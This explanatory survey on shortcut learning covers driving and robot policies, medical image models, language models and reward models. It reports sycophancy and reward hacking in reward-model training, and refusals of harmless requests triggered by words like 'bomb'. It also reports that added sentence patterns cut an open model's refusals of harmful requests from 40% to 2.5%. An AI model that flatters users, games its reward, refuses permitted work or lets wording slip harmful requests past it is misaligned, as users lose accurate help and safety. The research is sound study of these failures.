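A driver's last action is a cue that is easy to overlook. Drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier, so their last action predicts their next one very well. Suppose a recording contains ten frames per second, and the driver starts or stops braking once every five seconds. A rule that repeats the previous action is right on 49 of every 50 frames, or 98%. It is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is when the decision matters. If that rule controls a car that isn't braking, the car will never brake.

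*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking well from the light, but if the dashboard is removed from its input, it has to learn to detect pedestrians instead. The network with the dashboard in view has more information but drives worse, because it relies on an effect of braking rather than a reason to brake.

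"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games that added the expert's previous action to what an imitating policy could observe. In the games, the action appeared on the screen as a symbol. These policies predicted the expert's recorded actions well but earned lower rewards when they acted for themselves. More recordings did not remove the gap, because the previous action predicted the next one just as well in the new recordings. The paper also cites a driving experiment in which a network that saw past frames predicted human driving better than one that saw only the current frame, but collided more often when it drove.

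To find the real causes of the expert's actions, the researchers trained a single policy that could work with any subset of its input features switched off. They then compared subsets, either by letting the policy act and recording its reward or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. Both methods supply information missing from the recordings, but the first requires somewhere safe for a bad policy to act, and the second requires an expert who is available to answer questions.

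This is strong evidence that a cue can make a policy worse, because the researchers changed only what the policy could observe. The failure is shortcut learning but hardly goal misgeneralization, because a policy that repeats its last action isn't competently pursuing a different goal.

### Driving planners that rely on speed and route points

The same problem can occur without the previous action drawn on the screen, because a car's speed carries much of the same information. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in simulated driving. In the training data, a car that is stopped, for example at a red light, is nearly always still stopped in the next frame. The policy can therefore learn not to accelerate when its speed is zero, and may stay stopped after the light turns green. Requiring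 the network to also estimate speed from the camera image helped, because it forced the network to use the image.

Speed can be such a strong cue that cameras seem unnecessary. Researchers often test driving planners without letting them drive, by comparing their planned paths with the path a human driver took. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave this test to a small network that received no camera images. Its only inputs were the car's recent motion and a general command such as "turn left." On nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, its average distance from the human path was about 20% smaller than that of earlier planners that used cameras.

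A planner that cannot see other cars is obviously unsafe, so the test was at fault. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) explained the result in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* In about three quarters of the nuScenes data, the car drives straight ahead, so its current speed largely determines where it will be a few seconds later. They also tested planners that received both camera images and speed. Blanking out the images made the planned paths only somewhat worse, while a false speed could ruin them. Because both changes put speed in conflict with the view of the road, the results are much better evidence of what these planners used than the original score.

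Some cues improve driving, at least on the usual routes. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) studied planners that receive map points along the route, each in the middle of a lane. When a car drifts off course, steering toward the next point brings it back, even if the network has never learned to recover. Planners that received only commands such as "turn right" recovered less well. But when the next point lay well beyond a bend, planners relying on it could cut the corner.

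The car needs the route point to know where to go, and the point is misleading only when the straight line toward it leaves the lane. Removing it would therefore be a poor fix. The network needs to use the point to choose a route and the camera image to stay on the road, and it will learn to do this only if training includes enough bends where the two require different steering.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

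Newer robot policies take camera images and an instruction in words, and output arm movements. The instruction is supposed to determine the task, but in training, the camera's position or the arrangement of objects may reveal the task just as well.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies on datasets made of separate parts, each pairing certain instructions with certain camera angles, then tested the policies with the pairings changed. The policies tended to perform the task that had gone with the camera angle in training rather than the task in the instruction.

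Researchers traced the problem to how large robot datasets are assembled. Many laboratories contribute recordings, and each has its own room, camera position and set of tasks. A policy can recognize the laboratory from the background and so rule out most tasks without reading the instruction, much as the pneumonia detector relied on recognizing hospitals. Adding more laboratories of the same kind doesn't help much, because the policy can recognize each new one too. More variety within each laboratory's recordings and more overlap between laboratories both help.

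Two papers from late 2025 tested robot policies on altered versions of LIBERO, a popular benchmark of simulated household tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks fell to as low as 0%. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that modest changes could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the camera angle and the arm's starting position were among the most damaging.

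These falls could be capability failures rather than evidence that the policies followed a cue. A robot that sees a table from an unfamiliar angle may just misjudge distances. The robots' behavior after each change is more informative. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, policies kept making the same grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and behaved the same when the instruction was gibberish. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, changing the instruction also had little effect, and policies often ignored it altogether. A policy that succeeds with a meaningless instruction must be getting the task from somewhere else, most likely the scene.

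A policy can therefore score well on following instructions without using them. A test that puts two possible targets in the same scene and asks for each in turn would reveal this, because the policy could no longer infer the task from the scene alone.

### What incident reports can show about cause

Crash investigators can seldom rerun a crash with one condition changed. At Mountain View, the worn paint, the sunshine and the vehicle ahead were all present. Separating their effects would take more runs through the same place, for example with fresh paint in the same sunshine, or with worn paint and no vehicle ahead. Investigators can still use logs to rule out some explanations. At Mountain View, the timing of the first left turn rules out the loss of the lane lines as an explanation. Investigators can also check the logs for errors that recur at one location, and then test there.

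Waymo's filings also omit the work zones that its cars handled correctly, so the thirteen entries they list could be a large or a tiny share of the closures the cars encountered. Without those other cases, nobody outside the company can tell whether cones, signs or merging lanes made an entry more likely.

The company also decides how much to explain. The federal recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it blank in both the June and July versions of the work-zone filing. An earlier filing on a different problem, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives more detail. It concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's description mentions features it had designed to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. This suggests that a design choice was at least part of the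 cause.

When an error may have been learned, finding its cause requires an experiment. A company could use recordings from a car's sensors to replay its entry into a work zone in simulation, moving the cones in one run and removing the neighboring traffic in another, to see which change keeps the car out. Waymo owns all the vehicles in the June recall, so it is well placed to run these tests, but the recall form has no field for reporting them.

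## Which surface features do classifiers and language models take for the content?

The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues used as an example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. The researchers trained image classifiers on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the Indiana images for an outside test.

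### A pneumonia detector that recognized the hospital

The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The detector trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The hospital was a strong cue because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but 20% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

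The detector scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its score within either training hospital. The score dropped in Indiana because the detector could no longer raise it by telling the two hospitals apart.

To test whether the cue also did harm, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

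| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score at these hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital a patient came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the detector did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. Each Indiana score is uncertain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had more pneumonia.

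A separate network trained to name the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The researchers saw this network, not the pneumonia detector, respond to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it. These results alone don't prove that the pneumonia detector used the hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can encode a feature without relying on it, and that the way to test for reliance is to change the feature while keeping the clinical content the same. The experiment with different pneumonia rates is better evidence of reliance, because it changed how useful the cue was and the detector's scores changed with it.

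Testing a model on data from another hospital won't reveal that it relies on a cue found at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so Zech and colleagues warn that a detector for collapsed lungs might learn to find the tube. Such a detector could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Developers now often start from a *foundation model*, which they train on a very large collection of data and then adapt to many tasks, but the problem remains. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes the failure of brain-scan foundation models on unfamiliar datasets to the way the models encode images from each dataset.

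### Medical models that answer without the image

A vision-language model takes an image and a text question. The question's wording can act as a cue, and the simplest way to check whether the model relies on it is to remove the image.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on diagnostic quizzes from two medical journals, with and without the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. A description of the patient may be enough to answer some of the questions, so the score without images doesn't necessarily show a fault. The researchers therefore picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%.

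Much of the remaining information was in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. It had probably learned which answers tend to go with which questions and options, perhaps because the published quizzes were in its training data. With the images, the same change made the questions easier, and its score rose to 90.9%.

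For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues also replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This test does put the cue and the content in conflict, although some of the new pictures may just have been harder to read.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested slightly newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without any images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, but that figure includes lucky guesses. On a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its score. With 20 percentage points subtracted from each score to account for guessing, that share falls to 57%.

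Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of the microscopy questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so lucky guesses could account for much of what was removed.

The researchers also trained a small language model that cannot process images on a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Evidently, a model can work out many of the answers from the wording of the questions. This doesn't show that a model given both the wording and the X-ray ignores the X-ray.

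Models that depend little on images for some questions can depend heavily on them for others. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave ten sets of questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average accuracy on expert medical questions was 41% without the image and 43% with it, but on questions about scanned documents it rose from 12% without the image to 89% with it. These averages are a poor guide to GPT-5.5, which usually returned nothing when the image was missing.

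Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training allows a model to ignore the image. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question makes "yes" 95% likely and the image settles the answer. The uncertainty left by the wording is then 0.20, so learning to read the image can lower the loss by only 0.20. If the wording made both answers equally likely, the image would be worth 0.69.

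Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never corrects how a model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues showed ten open models blank images or images unrelated to the question. The models answered as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the model.

More ordinary training, on correctly matched pictures, made this worse. It raised the rate from 45% to 96% in one version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. When the researchers added blank and mismatched pictures and trained the model to decline them, the rate fell to 6%. But the model then also declined 22% of questions with the correct picture, up from 2%.

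### Word overlap in sentence pairs

Text classifiers had a similar weakness before chatbots became common. In a task called *natural language inference*, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A sentence that follows from another often repeats its words, so word overlap is a useful cue. It fails on this pair:

- The lawyer thanked the judge.
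- The judge thanked the lawyer.

In the pair above, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second doesn't follow from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote new pairs with complete overlap to test whether models rely on this cue, and their test became known as HANS. Earlier researchers had added the words "and true is true" to existing pairs, which reduces the overlap without changing the right answer. That weakens the cue, much as blinders did for Clever Hans, whereas in a pair like the one above the cue suggests the wrong answer.

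*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) later tested how much two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, depend on such cues. Both had learned the task from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The researchers had a language model propose cues, then edited sentences to remove each cue without changing the right answer. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested, and RoBERTa on six.

Negative words are another of these cues. In MNLI, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. BERT used some contradiction cues that didn't affect RoBERTa in the same way, although both models were trained on the same pairs. So one can't tell from a correlation in the training data whether a particular model uses it. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the classifiers on data in which the confirmed cues were balanced across the labels, accuracy on HANS rose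 by up to 12.6 percentage points.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for the question

A language model can also connect a grammatical pattern with a subject. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, illustrate this with two questions:

- Where is Paris located?
- Quickly sit Paris clouded?

Both have the same sequence of parts of speech, but only one means anything. A model they tested answered "France" to both.

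To study the cue in a controlled setting, the researchers trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 factual statements. Each subject area, such as places or creative works, had its own sentence patterns. When the researchers asked for the same facts using another area's patterns, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), from 92% to 51% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 94% to 40% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

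Changing the meaning affected the models' answers much less than changing the pattern. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, all three models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. The models needed a familiar pattern to do well, but it was rarely enough by itself. When the researchers filled it with random words, the models gave the original answer only 13% to 24% of the time, so the famous nonsense question about Paris is not typical of this experiment.

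The results for released models are harder to interpret. When classifying tweets as positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% with reworded versions of familiar patterns and 36% with reworded versions of unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues did not know which patterns GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a pattern as familiar for an example if the model had already answered correctly with it, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that was merely sensitive to wording would also tend to do better on the patterns that had already worked. The experiment with OLMo-2 is stronger evidence because the researchers chose the patterns themselves.

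### Refusals and alarming words

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Words such as "kill" and "bomb" are more common in dangerous requests than in harmless ones, so a chatbot could learn to react to the words. A conflict test would use a pair like this:

- How do I kill a program that has frozen?
- Which of these pills could I put in her tea without her noticing?

A chatbot that refuses questions because they contain an alarming word refuses the harmless question about the program and may answer the dangerous one about the tea, which contains no such word.

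Shaib and colleagues found a harmless request in OLMo-2's training data that asks how to "bomb an interview," meaning to do badly in one. The approved response is a refusal. If the reason was the word "bomb," the feedback itself taught the cue. But OLMo-2's behavior doesn't fit a simple reaction to the word. It refused the request in its usual form but answered when the researchers reworded it in a pattern borrowed from reasoning exercises. GPT-4o-mini also answered the reworded version.

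This single request can't show how often chatbots refuse harmless questions because of an alarming word. To measure that, researchers would need many harmless requests, each written with and without the word. Comparing refusals between the two versions would separate the word's effect from a general tendency to refuse.

Better evidence shows that sentence patterns affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Shaib and colleagues gave OLMo-2 a thousand such requests, and it refused 40%. They then added sentence patterns that did not change how harmful the requests were. Putting a pattern from reasoning exercises before each request cut refusals to 2.5%, while putting one from math exercises at the end raised them to 65%.

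### Do larger and more capable models rely less on such cues?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most chatbots said to walk. The short distance is a conspicuous cue for walking, but the car has to be there to be washed.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether to walk or drive to a place where the car was needed, at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked the same about a coffee shop, where it wasn't. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and needing the car shifted it toward driving by a roughly constant amount. In six models this shift was too small to change the answer at short range, and they switched to driving only between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. GPT-OSS-120B chose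 driving at every distance, mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 meters away.

GPT-OSS-120B's correct answer therefore doesn't show that it reasoned about the car. A model can also pass this sort of test by always choosing the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday problems in which a tiny edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp," removes the need for the cautious option. They took the rate at which a model chose that option when it was necessary and subtracted the rate when it was unnecessary. The difference, which they call *selectivity*, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that ignores the edit.

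Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4's rates were 92% and 31%, for a selectivity of 0.61. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, about the same as the human raters' 0.87. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only problems on which the raters largely agreed.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used harder problems without such pairs. They gave twelve models 1,145 tasks that are impossible as described, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and refusing to carry out the task 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time.

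These rates don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected tasks that had already fooled a strong model. Their benchmark also has no matching tasks that are possible, so it can't be used to identify models that object too readily. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the failures. GLM-5.1 noted the problem but went ahead anyway on 44% of the tasks, and models that had failed could often state the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it separately.

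Comparing sizes or versions within one family gives mixed results.

| Models, in order | Measure | Results, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Accuracy lost when the sentence pattern changes (Shaib and colleagues) | 51, 41 and 54 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters | Answers that treat a blank or wrong picture as evidence (Ahmed and colleagues) | 45%, 39% and 28% |
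| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Impossible tasks avoided (Wu and colleagues) | 44.5% and 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Impossible tasks avoided (Wu and colleagues) | 41.2% and 45.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 and V4 Pro | Impossible tasks avoided (Wu and colleagues) | 23.8% and 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 and V4 Pro | Selectivity (Li and colleagues) | 0.84 and 0.88 |

Size clearly helped Qwen2.5-VL, though even its largest version treated blank or wrong pictures as evidence more than a quarter of the time. Size did not help OLMo-2 with sentence patterns. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had trained all three sizes on data in which the pattern and the subject always went together, which gave a larger model no more basis than a smaller one for separating them.

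DeepSeek V4 Pro's results suggest that reliance on cues should not be treated as a single trait. The model had the highest selectivity of the ten that Li and colleagues tested, but came tenth out of twelve on the impossible tasks. In the selectivity test, the model has to choose between two options given in the prompt. In the impossible tasks, nothing in the prompt suggests that the model can refuse, so it has to question the request itself. A model may be good at weighing a hidden condition when choosing between options and still seldom object to what a user asks.

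Newer models can also be worse at noticing that an image is missing. On the medical questions that required an image, GPT-4o usually declined to answer without one and so scored only 3.4%, while GPT-5 usually answered. Asadi and colleagues found that some newer models described nonexistent images more often than older ones did. A benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards this change, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right.

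Prompts that seem to fix the problem need the same scrutiny. Wu and colleagues report that adding a short instruction helped models avoid many more of the impossible tasks. Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on problems with a hidden condition but did not improve its selectivity on their paired problems, apparently because it made the model more cautious in general. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model they tested on the pairs improved selectivity.

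These results are limited evidence about current models because the models tested are not the newest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still fooled by many of the impossible tasks in mid-2026, but both have successors. The evidence on sentence patterns is older and comes from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4. Shaib and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A reasoning model might notice that "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" isn't a question, but GLM-5.1's record on the impossible tasks suggests that noticing a problem may not be enough to change the answer.

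## What do reward models reward by mistake?

A reward model that has learned to follow a cue, such as length, passes the error on to the chatbot trained with it.

### Fitting a score to people's choices

A reward model gives each answer a single number r as its score. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns the scores of two answers to the same prompt into the probability that a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, prefers answer A to answer B:

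P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's, so equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers usually start from a trained language model and add a small layer that outputs the score, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. The reward model therefore inherits many features that have nothing to do with quality, and any of these can help predict the raters' choices.

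Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the score. Then an answer that is 200 words longer but equally good scores 1 point higher, and the formula gives a 73% chance that raters will prefer it. If the longer answer is worse by half a point, the chance is still 62%.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to why leaves change color in autumn. A long answer with bold text and an exclamation mark attributed the change to a hormone that doesn't exist, while a short, plain answer was correct. A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. That difference converts to only a 50.4% preference for the false answer, but a procedure that always keeps the higher-scoring answer would keep the false one every time.

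### How training enlarges a small bias

Training usually raises the chatbot's average score while penalizing it for moving away from the original model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that, at the best trade-off between the two, the chatbot gives an answer with score r with a probability proportional to that answer's original probability times e^(r/β). If one answer scores d points more than another, training to this optimum therefore multiplies the odds in its favor by e^(d/β).

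Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to give two equally good answers, one of them 20 words longer. At 0.5 points per 100 words, the longer answer scores 0.1 points more, which corresponds to a rater preferring it only 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, full training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^5, or about 148, so the chatbot gives it 99.3% of the time. Even if the longer answer were worse by 0.05 points, the chatbot would give it 92% of the time. Real training may stop before this point, but it still makes the longer answer more likely.

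Training a chatbot can also expose new errors in the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization pushes the chatbot toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers may therefore be a poor predictor of how the chatbot trained with it will behave.

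In Yang and colleagues' experiments on math problems, two reward models with similar accuracy had very different effects on the chatbot trained with them. A standard reward model picked the better answer in 67.9% of pairs, and one built with a method called InfoRM did so in 66.1%. Before this training, the chatbot solved 66.9% of the test problems. It solved 67.8% after training with the standard model, but only 48.0% after training with the InfoRM model.

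### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also favor something as specific as a single family of words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

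The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. They were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin." On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality.

The instructions explained part of this, but the increase from one model to the next made OpenAI suspect the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because that figure counts datasets, it doesn't show how often mentioning a creature raised an individual answer's score, or by how much. Differences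 between tasks can't explain the result, because each comparison used the same task, but the creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested whether the words themselves raised the score by adding them to otherwise unchanged answers.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy style. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's answers from training then became examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this could reinforce the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

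This case seems to involve two kinds of error. Within the Nerdy style, the reward favored the wrong thing, and the model correctly learned what was rewarded. The reward did not apply outside that style, so the model had generalized the habit too widely. OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed the reward, so it is unclear from this case whether a reward model fitted to human preferences picked up the cue by itself.

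OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress those words.

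### Which biases remain in recent reward models?

Length is the best-known bias, and developers have worked hard to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the unpadded ones 171. Since padding doesn't make a correct answer wrong, a reward model should choose both versions over the wrong answer equally often.

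An older reward model based on the language model DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Some reward models also still favor elaborate formatting. Shinoda and colleagues report results for three reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers. The models chose the better answer 87% to 93% of the time when its style was more elaborate, but only 46% to 52% of the time, about chance, when it was plainer. The best of the three had 70 billion parameters and was then the leading model on RewardBench, another standard test.

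Reward models also favor confident wording. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models gave wrong answers higher scores when stated directly than when hedged.

The tendency to reward agreement with the user has proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often each model favored the suggested answer.

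| Reward model | User suggests the correct answer | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | nearly 100% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

Ideally, the first column would be 100% and the second 0%. Agreement with the user probably explains only part of the DeBERTa model's 63%. The model ranked the answers to all these questions correctly when the user made no suggestion, but it favored the correct answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, so some of its original successes were probably lucky guesses. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of following the user, since it almost always favored the correct answer when the user endorsed it.

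*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often public reward models favor replies that agree with a user's misconception. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

A reward model may still reward sycophancy even when the rater is told to discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI model called Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviors, and the weight on sycophancy came out positive. Because the weights were visible, the researchers could forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviors, but this works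 only for behaviors that developers have thought to name.

### Why more comparisons may not help

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that collecting more comparisons often fails to fix a bias learned from comparisons. They analyze *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic formula but scores an answer based on how much more likely training has made it.

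For each pair, let q be the preferred answer's quality minus the rejected answer's, and let s be the same difference in the cue. If the score is a weighted sum of quality and the cue, and differences in score are small, the weight that DPO gives the cue is proportional to

mean(q²) × mean(s) − mean(q × s) × mean(q).

The first term reflects a *mean bias*, meaning that preferred answers have more of the cue on average. The second is *leakage*, which arises because the cue and quality vary together. Suppose mean(q²) is 1, while mean(q) and mean(q × s) are both 0.5. The cue's weight is then zero only if mean(s) is 0.25. If mean(s) is 0.5, the model rewards the cue.

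If the average difference in the cue between preferred and rejected answers, mean(s), is zero, the model penalizes the cue. A developer who balanced the average length of preferred and rejected answers could therefore end up with a model that penalizes longer answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average difference in style between the two groups, acknowledges that this doesn't remove leakage.

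None of these averages depends on the number of pairs, so more pairs of the same kind only make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise. When Moya and colleagues reversed the correlation between cue and quality in tests with a small neural network, accuracy stayed around 25% even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

The result holds "generically," meaning except when the two terms cancel. One important exception is when the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with scores that depend only on quality. A model able to represent those scores would then give the cue no weight, given enough varied data. So the correlation between length and quality is not enough to produce a permanent bias without some other problem. For example, length may help predict the raters' choices even after accounting for quality, or the model may measure quality imperfectly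 and use length to compensate. Both are likely with real answers and real raters.

### Training on ties

To fix this, Moya and colleagues add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue, and pick the "winner" of each at random. The reward model described earlier gives 200 extra words 1 point, so in a tie where one answer is 200 words longer, it assigns that answer a 73% chance of winning. Training pushes the score difference up with a strength of 0.27 if the random label favors the longer answer, and down with a strength of 0.73 if it favors the shorter one, because the model's prediction was then further off. The average push is downward until both answers have the same score. Ties don't push the weight on quality, because the two answers are equally good.

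In the simplest version of the theory, the size of the effect depends on the share of ties and how much the tied answers differ in the cue. If ties make up a quarter of the data and their mean squared difference in the cue is five times that of ordinary pairs, the weight on the cue falls to at most 37.5% of its former size.

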